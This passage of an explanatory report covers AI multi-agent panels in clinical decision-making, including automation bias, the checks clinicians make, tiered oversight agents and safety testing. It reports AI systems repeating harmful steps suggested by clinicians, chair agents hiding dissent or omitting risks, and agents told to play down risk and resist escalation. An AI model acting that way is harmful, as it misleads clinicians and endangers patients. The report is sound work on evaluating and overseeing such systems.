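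*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports the lowest published rate of harm, from a trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. Harm, meaning that a pathologist adopted a wrong prediction, occurred in 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so pathologists adopted about one in ten of its wrong predictions. The overall rate was low more because the model was accurate than because pathologists caught its errors, and it would be higher for a panel that made more errors.

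### Acting on the advice, or against it

The fourth premise is that doctors will overrule a panel when they should. Doctors in Kenya overruled an AI adviser quite often, but most of the advice they overruled was correct.

The adviser, AI Consult, runs on an OpenAI model inside the medical record system of Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. It processes the notes as the clinician writes them and shows a red alert if it classifies something in them as wrong or harmful. The clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes one of them, Njeri, who heard a whoosh in the chest of an infant, and a specialist confirmed that the infant had a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed the sound on any other day, and she credits the tool, which double-checks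 her work.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) covered 39,849 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Independent reviewers rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial did not establish that patients benefited.

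Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated 91.8% of the AI's outputs as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4.2% as somewhat or clearly unsafe. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 284 of the clinicians' decisions justified. Even if all 284 were among the 805 cases where clinicians departed from some or all of the advice, the other 521 departures (65%) were unjustified.

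American doctors also left good advice unused. Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write management plans for NOHARM cases, some with conventional resources and some with access to GPT-5.4. AI assistance improved the plans. But when physicians used the model, they averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it and left out many of its appropriate recommendations. If they had adopted everything it suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and GPT-5.4's. This supports reading the advice more closely, but doctors who adopt all of it are no longer overseeing the model.

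In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians erred in the other direction. The rate of trusting wrong outputs was 23.9%, and the rate of distrusting right ones was 4.6%. The difference may arise because AI Consult criticises a plan the clinician has just written and may want to defend, whereas in many experiments the AI gives a finished answer to someone who is still unsure. A panel's recommendation is usually a finished answer, so uncritical acceptance is probably the larger danger.

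*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a field trial of a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, and it gives no sign that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from those of doctors who had not. This is reassuring about automation bias, but it also means that the assessments had no detectable effect on the doctors' decisions.

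### Whether several specialists persuade more than one

The doctors in all these studies received advice from one system. No published trial appears to have tested whether doctors find the same advice more persuasive when software presents it as the view of several specialists.

The closest experiment used lay people. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked 348 online workers to predict a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants made a first guess, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then decided. Each adviser was a simple statistical model with exactly 70% accuracy, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

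Three advisers improved accuracy over one, and five gave no further gain. Participants relied too much on advisers who all agreed. A single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. Presenting the advisers as more human did not increase conformity on average, which suggests that a panel's unanimity may sway people more than its job titles do. (Titles are no reason for trust either: Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to give them weight only where the specialist reasoning is evident.)

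If doctors react the same way, a panel should show them its initial votes. Its final votes are usually unanimous, as described earlier, and unanimity encouraged overreliance here.

*CHORAL* (2026) is a rare study of clinicians who could see disagreement inside a panel. Its agents assess different kinds of health data that patients collect themselves, and an orchestrator combines their assessments into a prognosis. Clinicians valued seeing where an agent's assessment differed from the orchestrator's, particularly when the reasons were visible. They rated the system much higher than the alternative they tried for helping them recognise other interpretations, but their ratings of the risk of inappropriate judgment did not differ. These ratings are opinions, and the study did not establish that clinicians relied on the system more when it was right and less when it was wrong. No trial seems to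 have measured whether seeing a panel's votes or disagreements helps doctors catch its errors, so developers who promote such displays as a safety feature are claiming more than the evidence supports.

### Remedies

**Forming a view first.** A doctor who settled on fosfomycin before reading the panel's answer would notice that the panel chose something else. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this order in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 American doctors and a customised GPT-4. One group read the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, pasted its answers into the system along with the case, and could then revise them. Both groups could also see a comparison of the doctor's view and the AI's.

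Doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 85%, those who answered before seeing it scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two AI groups was not significant overall, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among doctors who answered first, reading the AI's output improved those parts of the answer in 52 cases and worsened them in 12.

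The result doesn't refute the remedy, because the researchers planted no errors. A habit that protects against wrong advice could easily look useless, or slightly harmful, when most of the advice is good. The trial did expose a flaw in how the doctors shared their views. When they had pasted in their answers, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same influence, with both good and bad effects. Doctors should therefore write down their own view but not share it with the panel until the panel has answered.

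**Warnings beside the advice.** In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. The rating averaged assessments by three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

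This trial is the best evidence for any of the remedies, but it tested the benchmark figure and the light together, so either could be responsible for the gain. A panel that mixes models could produce a similar light from their separate ratings, as long as it collects them before any discussion. But if all the models make the same mistake, a green light might make doctors less careful than no light would.

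Explanations are a less dependable defence. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Conversing with the AI might do more to make clinicians slower to accept its advice, but Sayin, Schlicht and colleagues tested such conversations in *MedSyn* with another language model playing the physician.

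The evidence for limiting doctors' workload is indirect. It rests on the finding that people check less under mental load, and none of the trials above varied how many cases a doctor had to handle. A hospital could start by timing a proper check and scheduling no more panel consultations than its doctors have time to check.

**Review of overrides.** Experts at Penda reviewed a sample of decisions to follow or reject advice and found that most of the clinicians' rejections were mistakes, which nobody would have known without the review. Acceptances need review too, because when CORA's users gave up a right answer for a wrong one, the log would have recorded only an acceptance. A hospital can find such cases only if it has saved the doctor's initial judgment, which is another reason to write it down.

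None of these measures works if clinicians ignore the tool. According to OpenAI, Penda's effort to explain to its clinicians why and how to use AI Consult was crucial for uptake.

### Loss of skill

Doctors who catch a panel's errors today may become less able to do so after years of relying on it. Agweyu and colleagues warn of this and cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was observational, so different patients or heavier workloads could explain part of the fall.

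Spotting a growth is a visual skill, and there is less evidence about clinical reasoning. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* attributes the warnings about trainees mostly to viewpoint articles and surveys. The concern is still reasonable, because a trainee who always starts from a panel's finished synthesis gets little practice in listing possible diagnoses or weighing one specialty's advice against another's. A hospital could check for this by having its doctors work through some cases without the panel every year and comparing the results.

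### AI agents that oversee other agents

If doctors have too little time and miss errors, software could do some of the checking before a case reaches them. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built such a system, TAO, with the same lead author as MDAgents. It arranges its agents in three tiers, modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists. Each agent gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasons, and a yes or no on whether the case should go up a tier. The rule for moving up is

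escalate = (any agent asks for it, or the tier agrees on it) and the next tier accepts

If the next tier refuses a case, it sends the case back down with feedback. A final agent reads everything and decides, and the system can also call in a human clinician. It often did so when its agents were more than 90% confident but rated the risk as high or critical. This is sensible because a model's stated confidence is a weak guide to whether it is right.

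With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TAO beat the next-best method by 0.7 to 4.9 points on four safety tests, but most of these gains are small next to the reported margins of error. The fifth test is hard to interpret because the paper defines a lower score as safer but counts TAO's score as a win even though it was the highest. Removing the first tier hurt performance most, and the system worked best for its cost with the strongest models at the bottom. In Wu and colleagues' newer experiments, gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer. The two findings are compatible because TAO's first tier controls what the others examine, while a final reviewer in NOHARM revises every answer.

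These results don't show that layers of agents can replace a doctor's review. The tests cover problems such as unethical requests, manipulated images and hostile prompts, and language models graded some of the answers. The triage test measures whether the system chooses the action that fits an assigned ethical attribute, not whether it finds the patient who needs help first. None of the five tests requires an agent to find an old letter in a long record.

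The tiers can also fail together. Safety fell as the researchers added more agents instructed to play down risks and resist escalation, although it fell less than in MedAgents and MDAgents. If every first-tier agent overlooked an allergy, none of them would escalate the case because of it.

Kim and colleagues' study with clinicians supports using both kinds of review. Expert feedback raised TAO's accuracy on triage cases from 40% to 60%, so the doctors contributed something the tiers had not. Doctors may also have information missing from the file. For example, the woman's doctor can ask her whether an antibiotic has ever made her ill.

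## What a clinician should see and verify before using the output

A doctor can check a panel's advice only if the software shows how the panel arrived at it. If the screen says "cefalexin, all specialists agree" and nothing more, the doctor can either trust it or work the case up from the beginning. Zhu and colleagues conclude from their audit that even a unanimous recommendation needs a visible trail of evidence, votes and disagreements before it can support a clinical judgment. (Regulators ask a related question about whether a clinician can review such advice, discussed below.)

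### What the screen has to show

- **The source of each finding.** Clicking on "INR 4.8" should open the laboratory result. In *CHORAL*, every citation carries a code for the patient, the type of data, the week and the item, so a program can test whether the item exists. A single-agent version of the system sometimes cited items that did not, though invalid citations were rare, at about one in 9,000.
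- **The votes before and after discussion.** The initial votes are the better guide to uncertainty, for the reasons given earlier.
- **The dissenters' reasons.** These should appear in the agents' own words, because a chair's summary can leave them out.
- **Changes between rounds.** The screen should show which agents changed their answers and what evidence they gave for doing so.
- **Unresolved conflicts.** If two agents make incompatible claims about a scan, the clinician should see both claims next to the scan.
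- **The model behind each role.** Three specialist titles look less impressive when the same model's name stands beside all of them. One clinician who tried *CHORAL* did not expect to read every exchange, but felt more comfortable knowing that the answer had come through several reviews. All the agents ran on one model, and the paper itself warns against treating their agreement as independent confirmation.

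All this can easily be too much to read. The 22 clinicians in the *CHORAL* study rated the amount and organisation of the system's information slightly below that of the single-agent version, although the difference could be due to chance. Several said the full deliberation would be a burden during a visit, when they already have to follow the record, the medications and the conversation. They found the system more useful before the visit, and one wanted to see only "where they disagreed, what changed, and what is still unresolved."

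A good layout can reduce the burden. *Within the MDT Room* compared its interface with a plain transcript of the same kind of discussion, using 12 people with clinical backgrounds, most of them in their twenties. In the interface, coloured badges on each item of patient data show which agents relied on it and for which diagnosis. On a scale of 1 to 7, participants rated their ability to follow changes of opinion at 6.2 with the interface and 3.8 with the transcript, and mental demand at 3.8 and 5.4 respectively. They rated the panel of patient data and evidence among the top two features and a flow diagram of the debate lowest. These ratings are opinions, so they don't show that anyone reached a better diagnosis, and a long transcript is a weak baseline.

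The first screen should show the recommendation, the findings it depends on, the initial votes and any unresolved conflict. Clinicians can click to see the rest.

### What an agent's written reasons can tell a clinician

The reasons an agent gives a clinician may not describe how the model reached its answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested this with six models and 150 exam questions. Each model answered and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. When the researchers deleted the listed concepts from the question one at a time and asked again, the answer changed for only 23.3% of them. In a case about a newborn with a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini listed the mother's substance use as a key factor but gave the same answer without it.

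The models may still have used the other 76.7%. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on a lung X-ray, pneumonia is still the best diagnosis without the cough. This overlap between findings may explain why deletions changed right answers less often than wrong ones (21.2% versus 39.8%). Some answers would also have changed anyway, since one of the six models gave consistent answers in only 73% of repeated runs with nothing deleted.

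*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed single steps from models' written reasoning. Only about 10% of the steps affected the answer, and removing a step improved predictions about as often as it harmed them.

A longer explanation is not a reason to trust the output more. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), a study of 95 models, links failures of step-by-step reasoning to longer chains of steps and a weaker connection to clinical concepts. *AI Consilium* cites research in which explanations containing errors still increased physicians' agreement with the diagnoses offered.

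Written reasons are still useful because a clinician can check what they claim about the patient. If one says "Her kidneys filter at 28 millilitres a minute", the clinician can look that up, whether or not it influenced the model's answer. But the reasons are a poor guide to what the panel would recommend for a patient with healthy kidneys.

### Ten checks, in order

Nobody has tested this list as a whole on clinicians using a panel. The last column gives the basis for each check.

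| | Check | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Form a view before reading the answer | Seeing advice first encourages deference | Experiments, with mixed results |
| 2 | Confirm that the panel had the right, complete and current record | Agents cannot use a document they never received | How panels work |
| 3 | Compare the key findings with the record or image | Later agents build on a false finding | Audit authors' judgment |
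| 4 | Read the initial votes | Discussion hides uncertainty | Experiments on exam questions |
| 5 | Read the dissent and open its evidence | One agent may have the decisive fact | Audit authors' judgment |
| 6 | See whether the agents agree for compatible reasons | If two reasons conflict, at least one is wrong | Audit authors' judgment |
| 7 | Look for specialist reasoning behind the role titles | A title gives the model no extra training | Audit authors' judgment |
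| 8 | Open the decisive reference | A plausible citation makes wrong advice harder to resist | Experiment with a single AI system |
| 9 | Ask which urgent action or safety check is missing | An omission leaves nothing on the screen to notice | Studies of errors, not of this check |
| 10 | Reject the advice or escalate if a check fails | More discussion does not repair a false premise | Audit authors' judgment |

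The audit measured how often panels fail in the ways that checks 3, 5, 6 and 7 address, but not whether clinicians who do the checks catch more errors.

Before reading the AI's answer, the doctor should write down the likeliest diagnosis, the next step and anything that could make that step dangerous, to guard against automation bias. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, even physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before judging the case themselves. Doctors who form a view first can still change their minds. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists diagnosed patients and then read an AI's suggestions. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, though they also dropped some right ones.

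The main evidence against clinicians answering before they read the AI's output is the trial by Everett and colleagues, which favoured reading the AI's answer first for the final diagnosis and next steps, but contained no planted errors. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, though the difference was not statistically significant. Answering first may, however, increase patients' trust. In an experiment in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician had assessed the case independently before looking at the output.

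The doctor should also keep this view out of the panel's input. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested this risk on 61 difficult published cases by giving models notes from an imaginary clinician who had missed the diagnosis and proposed harmful next steps. With these notes, GPT-4o included the right diagnosis 29.8 percentage points less often and repeated 78% of the proposed steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient. Gemini 3 Pro, on its highest reasoning setting, included the right diagnosis as often as it did without the notes, but still repeated 11% of those steps.

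When a referral letter contains a colleague's opinion, telling the model that the opinion is uncertain may help, since such prompts restored the lost diagnostic accuracy in the three models tested with them. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests, as an idea to test, recording the clinician's and the model's judgments separately before either influences the other.

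To check the record, the clinician looks at the patient's name, the date of the latest results and the list of documents that the panel received. For the woman with the bladder infection, that list would show whether the software had loaded her old allergy letter. The software in *Within the MDT Room* turns the case notes into a list of symptoms, test results and scans, and sensibly lets the clinician correct it before any agent starts work.

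A doctor doesn't have time to trace every statement to its source, and needs to trace only those that would change the recommendation if they were false. In one case in the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI stated that a patient had a fever. The recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F, and the doctor noticed the error. If an image decides the case, the panel should name the abnormality and its location. If it doesn't, Zhu and colleagues advise treating the answer as an unverified hypothesis.

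If a finding turns out to be false, Zhu and colleagues recommend going back to the source data or rerunning the panel with the corrected facts, rather than asking the same agents to continue from the mistake.

A split in the panel's initial votes shows the doctor what to check, but it doesn't show which side is right. The doctor should open whatever the dissenter cites. One clinician in the *CHORAL* study did this after seeing two interpretations, going back to the patient's data to find which had better support.

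Agents can give different reasons without contradicting each other. If one recommends a scan because the patient's calf is swollen and another because her oxygen is low, both can be right. Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. The 8.8% figure probably exaggerates how much their reasons differed, because even the same model shared only 3% to 13% of its concepts between runs. The measure may therefore count a change of wording as a new reason.

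Contradictory claims are the warning sign. In one case from the audit, agents linked the same sign in the skull to opposite rotations of the sphenoid bone, yet a reviewer wrote that their analyses were consistent. In another, the chair answered "yes" in the first round and "maybe" in the second, although the study findings it was given had not changed. Zhu and colleagues would treat either result as low confidence, however firmly the final report is worded.

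Clinicians should give weight to an agent's role title only if its text contains something a specialist would add. For example, a nephrology agent's comments on a drug should include how the patient's kidney function affects the dose. If the case depends on a tissue sample and the panel has no pathology agent, a pathologist should examine the sample.

Chanda and colleagues found that a citation can make a mistake more convincing. The doctor should therefore open the reference that the output most depends on and check that it supports the whole claim, covers patients like this one and is still current.

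Omissions are harder to catch, because doctors forget things too. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians working without AI achieved 50.5% adherence to guidelines. They mostly fell short by leaving out tests, treatments or safety checks, and seldom by proposing something unsafe. Reading AI recommendations raised their adherence to 70.0%. A panel can therefore remind a doctor of a forgotten step, but a doctor relying on memory may not notice when the panel's output omits one. Checking the output against a short fixed list works better: allergies, kidney function, pregnancy, blood thinners, and anything that has to happen today.

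When a check fails, the next step depends on what went wrong. If a laboratory value is wrong, the doctor should correct the record and run the panel again, or decide without it. A disagreement about what a scan shows should go to a radiologist, and a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable should go to the patient. If the software doesn't display the initial votes or the sources, the doctor cannot complete the checks and should treat the recommendation as an unverified suggestion.

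### Urgent cases, and when to leave the panel out

Doctors in the trial by Everett and colleagues spent more than ten minutes on each written case, with the output of only one AI to read. An emergency may not allow that. Four questions cover the errors most likely to cause harm within hours:

1. What would I do without the panel?
2. Are the one or two findings behind this advice true and current?
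3. Did any agent disagree at first, and on what evidence?
4. What could make this action dangerous, and what else can't wait?

This shorter version is also untested. It leaves out role titles and references, which take longer to assess and are less likely to reveal an immediate danger.

If there isn't time for even these questions, as in a cardiac arrest, the team should follow its usual protocol without the panel. A panel is also the wrong tool when nobody can supply a reliable record or when the only open question is what the patient wants.

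A simpler method sometimes predicts better than a panel. *CHORAL* predicted whether students would have problems with depression, anxiety, stress or sleep at their next assessment. For sleep, assuming that nothing would change gave a balanced accuracy of 69.8%, compared with 63.3% for the panel. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for people who will have the problem and people who won't.) Poor sleep tended to persist, so the latest result was a good forecast.

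### An invented case: a contrast scan and failing kidneys

The following patient and panel are invented. A 71-year-old man has been breathless since yesterday, with a sharp pain when he breathes in and a swollen left calf. His blood pressure is normal and his chest X-ray is clear. His doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. This morning's blood test shows that his kidneys filter at 22 millilitres a minute, about a quarter of the normal rate.

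In the initial vote, the emergency medicine and respiratory agents choose a contrast CT, which shows the lung arteries using an injected iodine-based dye. The nephrology agent objects that the dye could harm the man's kidneys and prefers a ventilation-perfusion scan, which compares air and blood flow in the lungs without that dye. The chair's report describes CT as the fastest and most accurate test and omits the risk to the kidneys. All three agents approve the report, and the screen displays "Contrast CT now. All specialists agree."

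| Check | What the doctor finds |
|---|---|
| Own view first | "Probable clot, needs a scan." This helps only if the doctor also thinks of the kidneys |
| Right and complete record | No problem: the panel had the morning's blood test |
| Key findings against the source | No problem: the calf, the X-ray and the blood pressure are as stated |
| Initial votes | **Two to one, not unanimous** |
| Dissent and its evidence | **A filtration rate of 22, which the laboratory result confirms** |
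| Compatible reasons | No problem: the first two agents' reasons fit together |
| Specialist reasoning | **A warning: the nephrology agent's final statement does not mention the kidneys** |
| Decisive reference | A guideline that recommends CT; its advice on kidney disease may be on another page |
| Missing safety check | **Kidney function before an injection of contrast dye** |

The doctor can see the problem immediately from the initial votes and the dissent, but not by comparing the stated findings with the record, because every finding in the report is true. If the software hid the votes and dissent, or if all three agents had overlooked the kidneys from the start, the question about missing safety checks would be the doctor's best remaining chance of catching the problem. The short version for urgent cases includes both methods.

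The doctor still has to decide about the scan, and the majority may have been right. A missed embolism can kill within hours. Researchers dispute how much kidney damage contrast dye causes, but the concern is greatest for patients with an eGFR below 30. A ventilation-perfusion scan is a reasonable alternative for a stable man with a clear chest X-ray, if the hospital can do one soon. An ultrasound of his calf needs no dye, and a clot there would justify treatment while he waits. If his blood pressure fell, the danger from the embolism would outweigh the risk to his kidneys, and the team should not delay a CT to protect them. A call to the radiologist or a kidney specialist would help if the decision is close.

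His kidney function also affects treatment. When a clot is likely, doctors often start a blood thinner before the scan. The usual choice, low-molecular-weight heparin, builds up in patients with failing kidneys and can cause bleeding. Even if contrast CT is the right test for this man, a doctor who relied on the chair's summary could give him the wrong drug or dose while he waits for the scan.

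## What testing has to show before a panel is used on patients

The doctor with the breathless patient could catch the chair's omission early only because the software displayed the initial votes. Before using a panel, a hospital needs to know how often the panel omits a warning like that one, whether the software still displays the warning, and what doctors do when they see it.

Assurance means establishing, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main product is a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence in writing. For example, the safety case for a panel that advises hospital doctors on antibiotics for adults with urinary infections might include the claim that the panel never recommends a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. The argument is that a fixed rule extracts allergies from the whole record and blocks matching drugs, whatever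 the agents conclude. The evidence is a test on 500 past records, 100 of which mention the allergy only in an old letter. If the rule can't read scanned letters, the safety case should state this limitation and name the person who will ask the patient about allergies instead.

### Five claims and the studies that could support them

| Claim | Study that could support it | What the study cannot show |
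|---|---|---|
| The panel gives better advice than a single model of equal cost | Benchmark: both answer the same questions with the same amount of computing | Whether the advantage holds for real, untidy records |
| Dissent survives to the screen | Process audit: reviewers follow votes and findings from the first analysis to the display | Whether clinicians read the dissent |
| The panel's errors are of tolerable kind and severity | Replay of past cases: physicians grade every error for harm | How the panel copes when results are still missing |
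| The uncertainty signal picks out wrong answers | Silent running beside normal care: the panel analyses current patients, but their doctors don't see its output | Whether clinicians respond to the signal |
| Clinicians decide better with the panel than without it | Prospective trial with patient outcomes | Very rare harms, or the effects of a later version |

*MDIA* (2026), which presents a multi-agent diagnostic system, cites a review of 20 studies in which every agent design beat its baseline model. The median gain for single agents with tools was 53 percentage points. A gain that large probably comes from what the tools can look up or calculate, so it isn't evidence that discussion between agents helps. The paper also warns of a conflict of interest when a company that sells models publishes the benchmark, as OpenAI did with HealthBench.

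The panel and the single model should answer the same cases, because this makes a difference between them easier to detect. For example, a single model might make a severe error in 9% of cases. If the panel corrected the error in 5% of all cases and introduced a new one in 2%, its error rate would be 6%. A study would need about 600 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, whereas NOHARM had 100. If each system answered a separate set of cases, the study would need about 1,200 per system.

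**Process audits.** Zhu and colleagues only observed their panels, but a hospital can also introduce faults deliberately. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, suggest testing whether an agent detects a failed, missing or contradictory result from one of its tools. On a panel, a tester could insert the false INR of 4.8 from the earlier example into the cardiology agent's analysis and count how many of 100 recommendations repeat it. Security testing belongs in the same programme because a compromised agent can influence the rest of the panel.

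Past cases are easy to test on because the decision, and often the outcome, is already known, but they can make the software look better than it is. *Large Language Model Versus Multidisciplinary Team* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) started with 269 pancreatic cancer cases that a hospital team had discussed, but tested a single model only on the 125 with complete, structured records. The model matched the team's broad choice of initial management in 119 of them (95.2%). Gaps in the records of the other 144 cases could have caused it to make errors. Comparing broad categories also misses dangerous differences, since a safe and an unsafe dose of the same drug would both count as a match. The researchers call the end point coarse and support only supervised, exploratory use.

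*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect patient care. During this testing, the panel has to work with whatever the record contains at the time. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds that silent evaluation exposes a system to the real mix of cases, which older data may not reflect. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, NHS researchers tested chest X-ray software this way, hid its output from radiologists and clinicians, and used the results to prepare a safety case.

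A silent run can't reveal automation bias, because no treating doctor sees the advice. It also can't settle every disagreement between the panel and the doctors, since the patient receives only the treatment the doctors chose. Independent reviewers have to judge those cases. The hospital also needs a rule, written in advance, for alerting the doctors if the panel flags something urgent that they have missed.

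The prospective design of *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* would suit a panel well, although the study tested two single models. A cancer team discussed 17 patients as usual and made its decisions, then read the models' recommendations and could change those decisions. The researchers therefore knew what the team would have done unaided. The models led to a substantial improvement in one case (6%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 29%) by pointing out a follow-up examination that nobody had done. Given that interval, help of this kind could be very rare or quite common.

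Measuring a panel's effect on patient outcomes takes far more patients. In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, treatment failed for about 2% of the 9,691 patients. A trial would need about 11,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, and more if each clinician treated many of them. A single hospital can't run a trial that large, but it can have independent reviewers grade its doctors' decisions with and without the panel, and use larger trials for evidence on outcomes.

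### How far published panels have got

Fan and colleagues searched for studies of medical agents published up to July 2026 and included 557. Most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulations, past records and small expert evaluations. Their table of representative systems lists only exam-style benchmarks for MedAgents and MDAgents. ColaCare and the Multi-Agent Conversation design have been tested on past patient cases, and MAI-DxO has been tested in interactive simulation. The table lists no prospective test for any of these five panels. The study count is provisional, and the researchers could not screen 445 records from one database, so they may have missed some studies. Ardic (2026), in a shorter review published in November, also found relatively little prospective evaluation of clinical agents in routine care.

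The claim about uncertainty has received the least attention. Fan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in health care, of which 95.4% used accuracy as the main measure and 1.2% assessed calibration or uncertainty. Only 5% used data from real patient care.

Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center that would test MAI-DxO beyond simulated cases. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. This could show whether the system is still accurate with real patients. But the study as announced wouldn't show whether clinicians decide better with the panel, because that requires comparing doctors who have it with doctors who don't. Microsoft had given no start date by late October 2026.

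### Measuring how a panel works

A hospital can calculate the following four measures from a panel's saved logs and a set of expert-reviewed cases. None of the measures has an agreed pass mark, so the hospital should set its own before seeing the results.

**Findings traceable to source.** This is the share of findings in the recommendation that a reviewer can locate in the patient's record or images:

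traceable share = findings located in a source / all findings stated

A panel can achieve a traceable share of 100% by stating little, so testing must also measure the share of treatment-changing findings in the record that appear in the recommendation. For the woman with the bladder infection, these findings include her kidney function, the warfarin and the allergy letter. A recommendation that mentions the first two correctly but omits the letter has a traceable share of 100% but includes only two of these three findings.

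**Correct minority views retained.** The denominator matters most here:

retained share = correct minority views the clinician can see / cases where a minority was right at first

Suppose a minority of agents is right at first in 60 of 1,000 cases, and the panel overrules and hides that view in 50 of them. The panel has then retained only 10 of 60 correct minority views, or 17%, even though suppression affects only 5% of all cases, close to the rate in the audit by Zhu and colleagues. The hospital should count separately how often the correct view also becomes the final answer, because a panel that gets the answer wrong but displays the dissent still gives the doctor a chance to correct the error.

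The precision of the deferral signal's AUROC depends heavily on the number of wrong answers. If a panel gets 30 of 300 cases wrong and the signal has an AUROC of 75, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 65 to 85.

Even an exact AUROC doesn't tell a hospital whether to rely on the signal. Fan and colleagues recommend calculating net benefit when a prediction leads to a specific action. Here the action is for a doctor to work up the case without relying on the panel. If *k* is the number of unnecessary work-ups that the hospital would accept to catch one wrong answer, then

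net benefit = wrong answers flagged − (right answers flagged / *k*)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the signal flags 50 of the wrong answers and 150 correct ones. If *k* is 9, the signal's net benefit is about 33 (50 − 150/9), while the net benefit of working up every case is 0 (100 − 900/9). If *k* is 19, the net benefit is about 42 for the signal and about 53 for working up every case. A hospital that would accept 19 unnecessary work-ups to catch one error should therefore not let its doctors rely on the panel's unflagged answers.

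**Change of answer on re-run.** As in the spine surgery experiment, this has to be corrected for chance. The simplest correction divides the observed change by the change that chance would produce:

corrected change = share of cases that change / share expected to change by chance

The corrected change is 0 if a panel's answers never change between runs and 1 if they change as often as chance alone would produce. If a panel recommends surgery for 90% of patients and more tests for the rest, chance alone would change 18% of answers (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If two real runs differ in 8% of cases, the corrected change is 0.44 (0.08 / 0.18). Some re-runs should also use a moderately different chair.

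### What 300 cases without a severe error prove

Suppose that a hospital runs a panel silently on 300 patients and reviewers find no severe error. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A panel that makes no severe errors in 300 test cases could still have a true severe error rate of about 1%. At that rate, a hospital that consulted the panel 5,000 times a year could see about 50 severe errors. When testing finds no severe errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases. A single severe error in the 300 cases would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

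The calculation assumes that reviewers spot every severe error. If they spot only 80%, the bound after a test that finds no severe errors rises from 1.0% to about 1.2%. The calculation also assumes 300 different patients, so running 30 cases ten times each would not be enough. All 300 should go through the same version of the panel and resemble the patients doctors will use it for.

A panel that made no severe errors in 300 cases would still be remarkable. The best single model in the first NOHARM study made a severe error in about 9% of cases, or about 27 in 300 cases of similar difficulty. A hospital is more likely to find some errors and have to decide whether they are tolerable. It can compare them with the errors its own doctors make on the same cases, and then test how many of the panel's errors those doctors catch.

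### Local patients and subgroups

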